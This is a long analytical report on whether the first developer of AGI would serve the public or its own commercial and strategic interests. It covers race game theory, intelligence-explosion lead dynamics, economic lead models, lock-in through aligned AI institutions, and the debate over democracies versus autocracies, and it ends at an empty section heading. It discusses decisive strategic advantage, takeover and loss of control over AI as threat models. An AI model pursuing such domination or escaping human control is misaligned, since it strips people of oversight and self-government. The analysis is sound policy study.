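# Would the First Developer of AGI Serve the Public or Its Own Interests?

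## The question, the actors and the three kinds of interest

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Companies in several countries are trying to build it, and the United States, China and the European Union all use industrial policy to support their own efforts. Whoever builds it first will have to choose whether to spread the gains widely, sell it for the highest price they can get, or use it to gain power over rivals. People who study AI disagree about which of these the first developer would prioritize, and about whether it matters who that developer is.

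The developers' stated purposes do not settle whose interests they would serve. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American AI companies, are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, OpenAI's stated purpose is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and Anthropic's is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

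Almost anything a developer does for the public also benefits the developer. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), writes that the company buys huge amounts of computing power and brings more of its supply chain in-house because it believes in "universal prosperity". He may be right that this gives more people access to AI. But a company that wanted only market share would do the same, so an outsider cannot infer OpenAI's motive from these decisions.

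### What counts as AGI

The definition above comes from Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND. The many other definitions cover different sets of machines. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* uses "generally smarter than humans", which is a different condition because a system could do most paid work without being smarter than people in general. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and test for it with the kinds of test that psychologists use on people. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can do.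 *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that Hassabis's definition leaves out physical tasks such as walking, and that human cognition is not general.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, checked whether several families of definition support the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance supported it. Those based on psychological testing, graded levels of capability and the efficiency of learning new skills did not, and economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing labour. He did the scoring himself on sources from 2024 and 2025, so the particular results may be out of date, but they show that the answer depends on the definition.

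The same thing happened in public in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said it had arrived. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. On one benchmark of learning in unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Musser interviewed researchers that month for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, and they disagreed just as much. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, while Joscha Bach thinks a truly general system would learn from far less data than today's models need.

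For some years, the definition of AGI had financial consequences for OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) recounts that Microsoft stood to lose part of its rights to OpenAI's products if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) published in October 2025, the two companies would share revenue until an expert panel verified AGI. In April 2026 they removed this condition, and payments now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Aguilera Briones grants that a definition can be good even if it comes from a party that profits from it, but such a definition makes a poor public standard.

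The RAND definition suits this question because revenue and power both come from getting tasks done. A drawback is that Abraham and colleagues assume AGI is a break from earlier AI, with materially different payoffs. If capability instead improves gradually, task by task, there may never be a "first" developer, only one that is somewhat ahead on most tasks.

### Who the first actor could be

In this report, "the first actor" means the company, government or coalition that first has AGI at its disposal, including whoever decides on its behalf. The definition puts more weight on who decides how to use AGI than on who built it, because they can be different people.

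A company is the obvious candidate to develop AGI first. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) wrote that he knew of no frontier AI project run by a national government. He expects an AGI company to pursue profit to a significant degree, but less purely than an ordinary firm, because its products, and not just its dividends, could change its shareholders' lives.

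A government could run its own project, like the Manhattan Project, or work through companies, as the United States does to get its weapons. The US government typically owns no stake in Lockheed Martin or Boeing, but it is their main buyer, stations its own staff at contractors' facilities, and can order firms to put its contracts first. If it used those tools for AI, a company might own the model while officials decide who may use it. Abraham and colleagues assume this kind of guidance in their analysis, treating each country as a single player that guides its firms.

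A coalition of states could, in theory, be the first to develop AGI. Proposals include a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, and an AI version of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Bostrom doubts that the people who now hold power and money would agree to such a body, or that it could move fast enough.

Within any of these actors, a few people make the decisions. A democracy ran the Manhattan Project, but only a handful of congressional leaders knew of it, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt's death. At Anthropic, seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Bostrom thinks that the faster AI advances, the less written rules can steer it and the more will depend on the values and competence of whoever holds the key posts. So "the United States got AGI first"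 could describe a company with paying customers or a president with a classified programme that a dozen people know about, and one would expect them to behave differently.

### Public benefit, commercial interest and strategic interest

*Public benefit* here means gains to people who have no ownership stake in the first actor, no vote in it and no bargaining power over it. *Commercial interest* means revenue, profit, market share and access to capital for the developer and its investors. *Strategic interest* means military, political or economic power relative to rivals, whether a state, a firm or a single person seeks it.

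This notion of public benefit is narrower than the everyday one, which for most people includes a government making its own citizens richer. Citizens vote, so an elected government has a selfish reason to please them, and their gains are weak evidence of what it would do for people who cannot reward or punish it. Bostrom points out that Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. An American national project would leave the other 95.8% with neither a share nor a vote. He proposes that AGI be built by companies whose shares investors anywhere can buy, which would turn some of those outsiders into owners. That might be an excellent idea, partly because it does not rely on anyone's goodwill, but the new shareholders' gains would be a return on their investment, not a public benefit in this sense.

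The three interests overlap constantly, and a few cases show where they come apart.

Suppose a company sells an AI that diagnoses disease. Each diagnosis costs the company $5 to run, and hospitals in rich countries pay $50, so both patients and investors gain. Now a clinic in a poor country offers $8. The company still makes $3 on each diagnosis at that price, as long as its richer customers do not demand the same terms. It must choose between the patient and its own money only when the clinic can pay less than $5. Bostrom notes that rivalry among several AGI companies could also take away a substantial part of the profits. Buyers would then get cheap diagnoses even if no one had set out to help them.

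Next, suppose a company finds that its new model is good at breaking into computer systems, and withholds it. People whose banks and hospitals run on weak software are safer, and the company forgoes sales. (OpenAI scrapped the release of its latest model in late September 2026 amid security concerns, CNA reported.) But the company also avoids lawsuits and angry regulators, and it can keep using the model internally while its competitors use worse ones. Bostrom observes that a company may refuse to offer a product because it would harm shareholders in the long run or because it violates the mission. These refusals look the same from outside. A better indication of the company's motive is whether it then passes the flaws the model finds to the people who can fix them or keeps them for itself.

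Finally, a government allows its companies to supply a model only to allied governments. Bostrom expects such pressure, because a general system that helps a business plan its logistics can also help an army. The companies lose customers and money, yet people in the excluded countries may be worse off. A commercial sacrifice is therefore weak evidence of public spirit, since it may be made for strategic gain. A respectable defence of the policy is that keeping a dangerous tool from a reckless government protects everyone, including that government's citizens. One way to check this defence is to see whether the ban also covers the diagnostic software.

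### Saying, intending and doing

The claim that the first actor would prioritise the public might be about what the actor says, what it intends, or what it does when benefiting the public means giving something up.

AI developers have made many statements about serving the public. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* opposes concentrating power among a few companies, governments or individuals. In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the 318-page document uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times and warns investors that the company "cannot assure" them of achieving that purpose. Such warnings are standard legal caution and do not show bad faith. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the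 filing as an attempt to claim a grand mission while sounding like a normal company, and thought it played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Google's 2004 prospectus is a precedent for discounting such statements. It included the motto "Don't Be Evil", as Ortutay (2026) recalls in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, but the motto was not binding.

Intentions might well be sincere, but outsiders cannot inspect them, and the people who hold them may be wrong about themselves. Nobody has yet had the kind of power in question. People within an organisation also want different things, and the ones whose intentions matter in the end may not have joined yet.

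That leaves conduct as evidence. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The motives predict different actions only in that situation, so only then can conduct help tell them apart. If a company gives up a month of sales while five rivals watch, that is some evidence of its motives, but it doesn't show what the company would do if it had AGI and no close rival.

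Generosity might also come to require less sacrifice. Bostrom imagines AI eventually opening up resources on an astronomical scale. If one owner held 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, every living person could have about ten solar systems. Even a slightly generous winner would then be enough to provide for everyone. But Bostrom also notes that some people want to have more than other people do, a desire that no amount of resources would satisfy.

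### The vocabulary of incentives

Arguments about what a first actor would do use a few terms from economics and game theory. An *incentive* is anything that makes one choice more attractive to the chooser than another. A *payoff* is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, counting everything the player cares about. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

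Abraham and colleagues use these in a game where two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that skimps on reducing risk. Exactly one country gets AGI first. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20. If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first, while a country that accelerates alone has a 75% chance. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall to reflect the added risk of catastrophe.

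| Choices | Expected payoffs if the cost is 10 | Expected payoffs if the cost is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 70 for the faster, 30 for the slower | 50 for the faster, 10 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

With a cost of 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. It gets 70 instead of 60 if the rival holds back, and 50 instead of 30 if the rival accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 50, though both would have got 60 by holding back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. If the cost is 30, accelerating is still better against a fast rival, but against a cautious one it gives 50 instead of 60. There are now two Nash equilibria, both cautious or both fast, and each country wants to be cautious if it can trust the other to be. Game theorists call this a *coordination game*.

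An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than whoever is choosing. When the cost is 10 and one country accelerates alone, that country gains 10 and does not factor its rival's loss of 30 into its decision. The table leaves out people outside both countries. The public, in the narrow sense used here, figures in a payoff only if a player cares about it.

This argument doesn't assume greed. A government that cared only about human welfare, and believed its rival would use AGI to oppress people, could also value being first at 100 and second at 20. It would then have the same reason to hurry.

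### The argument that identity matters

The case for caring which actor comes first needs four premises:

1. Someone gets a usable lead, where a lead is the time by which the first actor is ahead of the next one at the same capability.
2. The lead turns into lasting power.
3. The candidates would use that power differently.
4. Nothing outside the actor, such as competitors, courts, voters or allies, forces the same choice on all of them.

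Each is open to dispute. Abraham and colleagues allow that latecomers might benefit from the first developer's efforts, perhaps so much that coming second would be better, in which case a lead would not necessarily bring power. Bostrom describes how outside pressure could cancel the effect of a real difference in values. If one company gives up profit by declining to build a harmful product, another may build it instead.

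The four premises are not independent, so it would be a mistake to give each a probability and multiply them together. A company a few weeks ahead has to keep selling and keep hurrying, whatever its leaders believe. With a lead of several years, it could act on their beliefs, good or bad. So evidence that the lead will be long is also evidence that competitors will not dictate what the first actor does, though courts and voters still might.

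## Whether being first gives lasting power

A company that gets AGI three months before its nearest rival would at first gain three months of extra sales, which would matter little to anyone else. Some people think the lead could matter for centuries, because AI can do AI research. If the leader's systems speed up its research before the rival has equally good systems, the leader pulls further ahead, perhaps so far that nobody could resist it.

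In a 1965 passage quoted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Good was comparing machines with people, but Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* applied the idea to competition between developers and used the term *decisive strategic advantage*. This means that an actor has technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sytsma 2026, *Decisive Economic Advantage*). An actor can have this kind of advantage without using it. If the first actor had it, other people would depend on that actor choosing not to use it.

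### How a small lead could grow

Suppose AI systems become as good at AI research as human experts and cost about as much to run as today's systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading developer's computing power could then run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. These AI researchers would find ways to make AI smarter or cheaper to run, giving the developer more and better researchers to find further improvements. This loop could be quick because it doesn't require new factories.

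A small calculation shows how accelerating progress affects a lead. In it, each generation of models is an improvement of the same size, and the follower travels the same path as the leader three months later. If every generation takes 12 months, the leader is always a quarter of a generation ahead, which customers might barely notice. In the accelerating case, the pace doubles with each generation, so the first takes 12 months, the second six, the third three, and so on.

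| Month | Generations completed by the leader | Generations completed by the follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 18 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 21 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 22.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 23.25 | 5 | 2.75 | 2.25 |

The follower is never more than three months behind the leader, but the gap between them grows from a quarter of a generation to more than two generations. Ord lists this widening gap among the dangers of self-improving AI because it makes a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

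In the example, progress would become infinite in month 24, which will not happen. Ord shows that such growth requires the *generation time*, the time it takes to complete the loop once, to keep shrinking towards zero. He expects the speeding up to end when developers cannot shorten the loop any further. After that, the gap settles at the lead divided by the generation time. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can currently take three months or more. If every generation needed a new three-month run, the follower in the example would never be more than one generation behind. Developers might avoid new runs by repeatedly improving the same model, though it is unclear how far that can go.

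*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a more detailed scenario that follows the same pattern. Over 18 months, AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The second half of that progress takes only about three months, so a rival three months behind on the same path would be halfway when the leader finished. The numbers are illustrative assumptions, partly taken from a group of forecasters, so they show how acceleration would affect a lead but are not evidence that research will accelerate.

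Whether being first gives lasting power depends partly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Economists summarise this in a number, *r*, for the returns to research effort. If *r* is above 1, each improvement adds enough research labour to bring the next one sooner, whereas progress slows down if *r* is below 1. Chan and colleagues report estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed at those levels after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed it down, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

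That condition is far from certain. The estimates rest on limited data, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and if their experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the little data available suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion. Tasks that AI cannot do might also slow the rest of the work.

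*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which the outcome depends mostly on how fast AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. The model leaves out AI with better research judgement than any human. But if it is roughly right, a rival with slightly worse but far cheaper artificial researchers could overtake the developer with the most capable AI.

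### How long leads last now

No AI model has recently stayed ahead for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines results from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

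How long rivals take to match a model's score is a better measure of its developer's lead than how long the model stays in first place. A model can lose first place because its own developer releases a better one, and a rival that takes over after seven weeks may have been close behind all along. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, and the increase is too small to show that the leaders are pulling away.

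The lag is longer for some abilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, and in September at about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The cyber figure is more relevant to power than the average, since a government could use cyber capabilities directly against a rival. The lag between countries also looks like about half a year. In Epoch AI's table, Qwen3.7-Max, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in May 2026, scores 153.2, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153.4.

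These comparisons mostly cover models that developers have released. Developers can also use a model inside their own organisation without releasing it to customers, which is called *internal deployment*. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use the systems that automate AI research internally first, so a lot of automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. The true lead could be longer than the public one, or shorter if the follower also has an unreleased model.

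AI already does much of the work at these companies. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In August 2026, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure how much faster research has become, because someone still has to choose the experiments and wait for the results.

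Chan and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, conclude that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. If so, the short leads of the last two years arose before an explosion could start, and they are weak evidence that later leads will be short too. They are better evidence of how far ahead a developer would be at the start of one, which is probably months.

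### When an economic lead grows by itself

A lead could also grow without an intelligence explosion. A country with better AI produces more, and it can spend the extra income on still more AI. Sytsma, in a study for RAND, built a model of this with a leading economy and a following one, in which AI can replace human labour perfectly. It tracks four gaps between the two:

- technology quality, or how good each side's AI is
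- deployment, or how widely each side uses it
- hardware, the physical capacity to run it
- capital, meaning productive assets that are not specific to AI

The gaps are measured in logarithms, so equal gaps mean equal ratios. When hardware is plentiful, the gap in income per person equals 0.3 times the capital gap plus 0.7 times the sum of the technology and deployment gaps.

Each gap affects the others. Better technology is easier to deploy, and deployment produces data and experience that improve the technology. Income pays for hardware, and a country that lacks hardware cannot deploy as much AI as it wants. But the gaps tend to close as the follower copies the leader's technology and the leader runs out of new places to use it.

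The simplest case is when hardware is plentiful. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps are equal, and each would shrink by 20% a year on its own. If each gap also adds 10% of its size to the other every year, both shrink by 10% a year and the follower catches up. If each adds 30%, both grow by 10% a year and the follower never catches up. More generally, gaps that would shrink on their own grow instead when the product of the two cross-effects is larger than the product of the two decay rates. In the second example, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 is larger than 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Whether a lead grows or fades therefore depends on how strong the feedback is relative to the decay, not on the lead's initial size.

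In the model, an intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing technology gap. A chip shortage limits the leader at first because the leader cannot deploy everything it has invented. But if the leader spends enough of its higher income on new capacity, it can expand faster than the follower can afford to, and the shortage then protects the leader.

Nobody knows how strong these effects would be, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation). The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, with extra advantages in technology, deployment and hardware that faded afterward. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half of the runs and slowly in the other half. The ranges in the table cover both cases.

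| Head start | Runs in which the gap tends to close | Runs in which the leader becomes 100 times richer within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

In the remaining runs the gap grew slowly, leaving the leader on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. Making the head start eight times as long mainly changed how extreme the result became and hardly changed how often the gap closed.

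One of the model's random values is the rate at which the technology gap makes itself grow, which ranges from −0.3 to 0.5. Any positive value makes the gap grow, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed the very thing that people disagree about. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps, so the table doesn't show that the leader has a 50% chance of becoming a hundred times richer. The top of the range also depends on Sytsma's simplifying guess that a quarter of the leader's extra speed in software survives as an advantage after the follower has copied what it can.

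Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, only 82 did so without an intelligence explosion, and 80 of these relied on reinvesting income in hardware. The purely economic route is therefore possible but rare, at least for the ranges Sytsma chose, so the argument still depends largely on whether AI research will accelerate itself.

The follower's chances of recovery also depend on whether there is an explosion. Sytsma tested a package of measures that begins once the leader is five times richer than the follower and restricts the leader's technology and its investment in hardware. At medium strength, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 67.5% of the cases without an explosion, but in only 6.2% of those with one. The explosive cases took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap, and the others took longer.

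Even a leader a hundred times richer than others may not be able to dominate the world. Sytsma cautions that a decisive economic advantage does not imply the ability to compel others by force. The model has no alliances or wars, and a much poorer country with nuclear weapons might still be able to refuse the leader's demands.

### How power could be made to last

Powerful states have declined in the past, but a first developer that achieved dominance might not. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI would make it feasible to avoid the usual causes of decline. *Lock-in* is a state in which some values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time.

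To last, an institution has to preserve its purpose. A written constitution cannot cover every new question, and later generations may interpret it differently. With AGI, the founders could store an entire artificial mind that shares their values, and their successors could ask it about situations the founders never imagined. Digital error correction would keep the mind accurate for millions of years, and copies stored elsewhere would protect it from local accidents.

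The institution also needs workers who carry out those values. Human officials have ambitions of their own, but AI systems could replace all of them if designers know how to give AI the goals they intend. Systems that keep learning might still change their values, so the institution could consult a fresh copy of the original mind before important decisions, reset its workers often, or let many copies with different experiences vote. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift that it wanted to.

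An institution with uncontested economic and military dominance could also protect itself from outside enemies. It could build loyal AI systems that far outnumber everyone else, which would let it watch anyone who might build weapons of mass destruction or a competing institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that it could pursue its values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions, unless it met aliens or ran out of usable resources. Those values could be good ones, such as ensuring that civilisation makes its future decisions democratically, which is one of their examples.

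The conclusion is about what is feasible, and the paper says little about whether anyone would want to do it. It also depends on solving the problem of giving AI the intended goals, which nobody has done yet. Most importantly for a first developer, the argument assumes dominance and does not explain how to achieve it. In one version, most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution. The argument therefore cannot show that a lead of a few months would bring lasting power. But it does raise the stakes if a lead brings dominance by some other route, because people could no longer count on the dominant power declining.

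### What could stop the leader

Rivals pick up the leader's ideas by reading its publications, studying its products and hiring its staff. In Gan's scenario, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to copy as it got closer. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

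This is a serious objection to the worked example above, in which the follower learned nothing from the leader. The objection is weaker if the leader speeds up enough. Gan assumes that copying closes about 11% of the gap each month, while the leader covers half the whole distance in the final three months. A leader that kept its best models internal might also give its rivals less to copy.

Stealing the leader's model would be a quicker way to catch up. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Someone who stole the model's files would immediately have equally good software, whether the lead had been three months or three years. But the thief would still need chips. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, it could run only a tenth as many artificial researchers,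 so the leader could start pulling ahead again and the thief would have to keep stealing.

Physical constraints may also limit a leader's advantage. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that a decade or more might separate AI that can fully automate research from AI far superior to humans, because hardware, data or missing theoretical insights could slow progress. Even a very capable AI scientist has to wait for experiments to finish. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. A leader that designs a better weapon also has to manufacture it, and even with its early nuclear monopoly, the United States did not gain control of the world.

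Some analysts worry that very advanced AI could find an enemy's nuclear submarines or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and that even superhuman AI would struggle to overcome them. Physical limits are less of a constraint in cyberspace, where the country or company in the lead can copy a new attack as soon as it is written. Chan and colleagues cite cyberspace as an example of a domain where a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one.

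Finally, rivals might act against the leader before its advantage becomes decisive. States have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to gain such an advantage. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt this would happen with AI. Politicians may dismiss superhuman AI as science fiction, sabotage might not work, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, so attacking the other's data centres would be extremely dangerous. But they think an attack would become more likely if a rival could see that an intelligence explosion was under way, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

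A leader could try to avoid an attack by hiding its progress or offering its rivals a share of the benefits. The threat of attack might therefore limit the leader's power even if no one attacked. If deterrence failed, the objection would be correct that the leader would not get lasting power, but the reason would be a war, which is the worst way to prevent it.

### How long a lead each argument needs

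If there is an intelligence explosion, a lead as short as today's could be enough to give the first developer lasting power. Open-weight models trail the leading models by four months. If research were going ten times as fast as it does today, four months would contain more than three years' worth of progress at today's pace. The leader would still have to be ahead when research reached that speed, which Chan and colleagues calculate would happen about a year and a half after full automation.

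The economic argument also works with a three-month head start if the feedback is strong enough. But the leader would then have to hold its position for about a decade to become a hundred times richer, while its rivals responded. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not claim that the institutions needed for lock-in would be feasible immediately after AGI, so the leader would have to stay dominant until it had built them, however long that took.

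If progress stays steady, a lead gives lasting power only if it lasts longer than rivals take to copy the technology and long enough for the leader to build whatever it needs to overpower them. If the leader needs new chip factories, building them would take at least two and a half years, while the longest lead on Epoch's index was about one year. One view is that superhuman AI would still be a decade away after research is automated, in which case a lead of a few months would be almost worthless.

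Only good security can prevent theft, however long the developer's lead. If a rival is willing to attack, the leader's safety depends on how long it takes to become able to defend itself after the rival notices the danger. A leader that spends a two-year lead building enormous data centres in plain view could be less safe than one that needs only two months to be able to defend itself.

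## Whether it matters which actor is first

Even if the first actor gets lasting power, its identity matters only if another candidate would have used that power differently. Most people trying to build AGI believe the candidates would differ in this way, and they tend to believe that their own side would use the power best. The physicist Max Tegmark says one camp among people who worry about AI safety argues that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is inevitable, so it had better come from their own group.

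People have made the "better us than them" argument for democracies against autocracies, for careful companies against careless ones, and for companies against governments or the reverse. The argument holds only if the favored actor has good intentions and a real chance of coming first, and if the harm done by trying to win doesn't exceed the benefit of that actor winning instead of its rival.

### Democracies before autocracies

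Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that democracies should develop superintelligence first, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects a lead of one to three years to give a military advantage like the one the American-led coalition had in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition lost 292 soldiers in that war, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. A dictator with that advantage could impose his will on other countries. At home, he could replace soldiers and police with robots that always obey, and use AI to check every citizen for disloyalty. He might rule forever, without the threat of coups and rebellions that earlier dictators faced.

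The argument doesn't require Americans to have better values than anyone else. Aschenbrenner writes that he doesn't know what the right values are, and he trusts democracy because it allows experiments, competition and the correction of errors. This makes the argument stronger, because it could hold even if American and Chinese leaders were equally selfish.

Altman made a different claim that year in the Washington Post. Losey (2024), in *The Future of AI*, quotes him asking whether the United States and its allies would advance an AI that "spreads the technology's benefits" or whether authoritarian states would use AI to entrench themselves. OODA Loop (2024) reproduces a passage in which he predicts that authoritarian governments would closely guard the scientific, health and educational benefits and force foreign companies to share their users' data.

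This is a claim about sharing, and evidence about freedom does not establish it. A government can respect its citizens' rights and still keep the gains from AI away from foreigners. If anything, Chinese companies have recently given away more than the leading American ones, since they often release open-weight models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, objects that users can remove the safeguards from such models, and notes that Chinese companies seem to be starting to keep their best ones to themselves. Giving models away is also a sensible way for a company that is behind to win users, so it may be weak evidence of what the same company would do if it were ahead.

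Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has developed the most detailed plan. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI, use it for military superiority, and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they cooperate. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) adds that members would share chips, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Less democratic countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and staying outside would become less attractive over time.

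The plan would share benefits widely, but on conditions. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI and have no voice in what their government does. They would also have no voice in whether their government joined the coalition, and would miss out on the benefits if it refused.

Amodei also doubts that democracies are safe. In the same essay he ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the actor he fears most, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI. A democratic government that wants to turn its army on its own people currently needs many soldiers and officials to go along, but with AI it would need very few. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and require strong oversight of autonomous weapons.

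Aschenbrenner prefers democracies because they can correct errors. They can do so partly because some people refuse unlawful orders, and AI could make those people unnecessary in any country. This is a serious problem for his argument, since a democracy might lose the ability that made it preferable in the process of winning the race. Amodei's safeguards could prevent this, but only if they were in place before the government had the technology, and he himself complains that legislation takes years while AI moves much faster.

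Other critics ask why an AGI under Chinese control would be worse. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that democracies need to be able to defend themselves, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

China's government already uses AI to watch and repress the Uyghurs, so it is reasonable to expect that it would use AGI to control its own citizens. Its behaviour at home is much weaker evidence of how it would treat other countries. Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know the Communist Party's intentions and that it might behave responsibly abroad. Democracies have not always behaved responsibly abroad. Britain and France, for example, ruled colonies by force while holding elections at home. Democracy's remaining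 advantage is that a later government can reverse what an earlier one did, as long as elections still decide who governs.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate a selfish argument for racing from a moral one in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). A country has a selfish reason to race if winning would make it safer and richer. It has a moral reason only if its victory would be much better for the world. They think both arguments fail, because racing increases dangers that remain after someone wins. Even if AGI did exactly what its owners wanted, they could misuse it, a rival could start a war to stop them, rapid disruption could make societies collapse, or people could gradually hand over their decisions to AI until they no longer controlled anything important.

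Laws, treaties and public debate could reduce these dangers, but they take time. Racing also encourages secrecy, because openness helps rivals, and voters cannot oversee a project they know nothing about. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also counts damage to liberal democracy among the dangers of a race, along with war between great powers and loss of control over AI. It points out that these dangers follow from the usual reasons for racing, which are that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that states care most about survival.

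Aschenbrenner answers that treaties would not hold, because either side could gain so much by breaking them, and that a lead makes caution possible. A country could spend six months on safety and stay in front if it were two years ahead, but not if it were only two months ahead. It could also gain a lead without cutting corners. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months mainly by restricting China's access to advanced chips and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models.

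That is a good answer if China would race anyway, but slowing a rival down can also convince it that it is in a race. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described a proposal by Amodei as an attempt to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of AI governance. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is committed to racing to superintelligence yet. If they are right, an American effort to beat China could push it into a race it might not otherwise have joined.

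### Careful laboratories before careless ones

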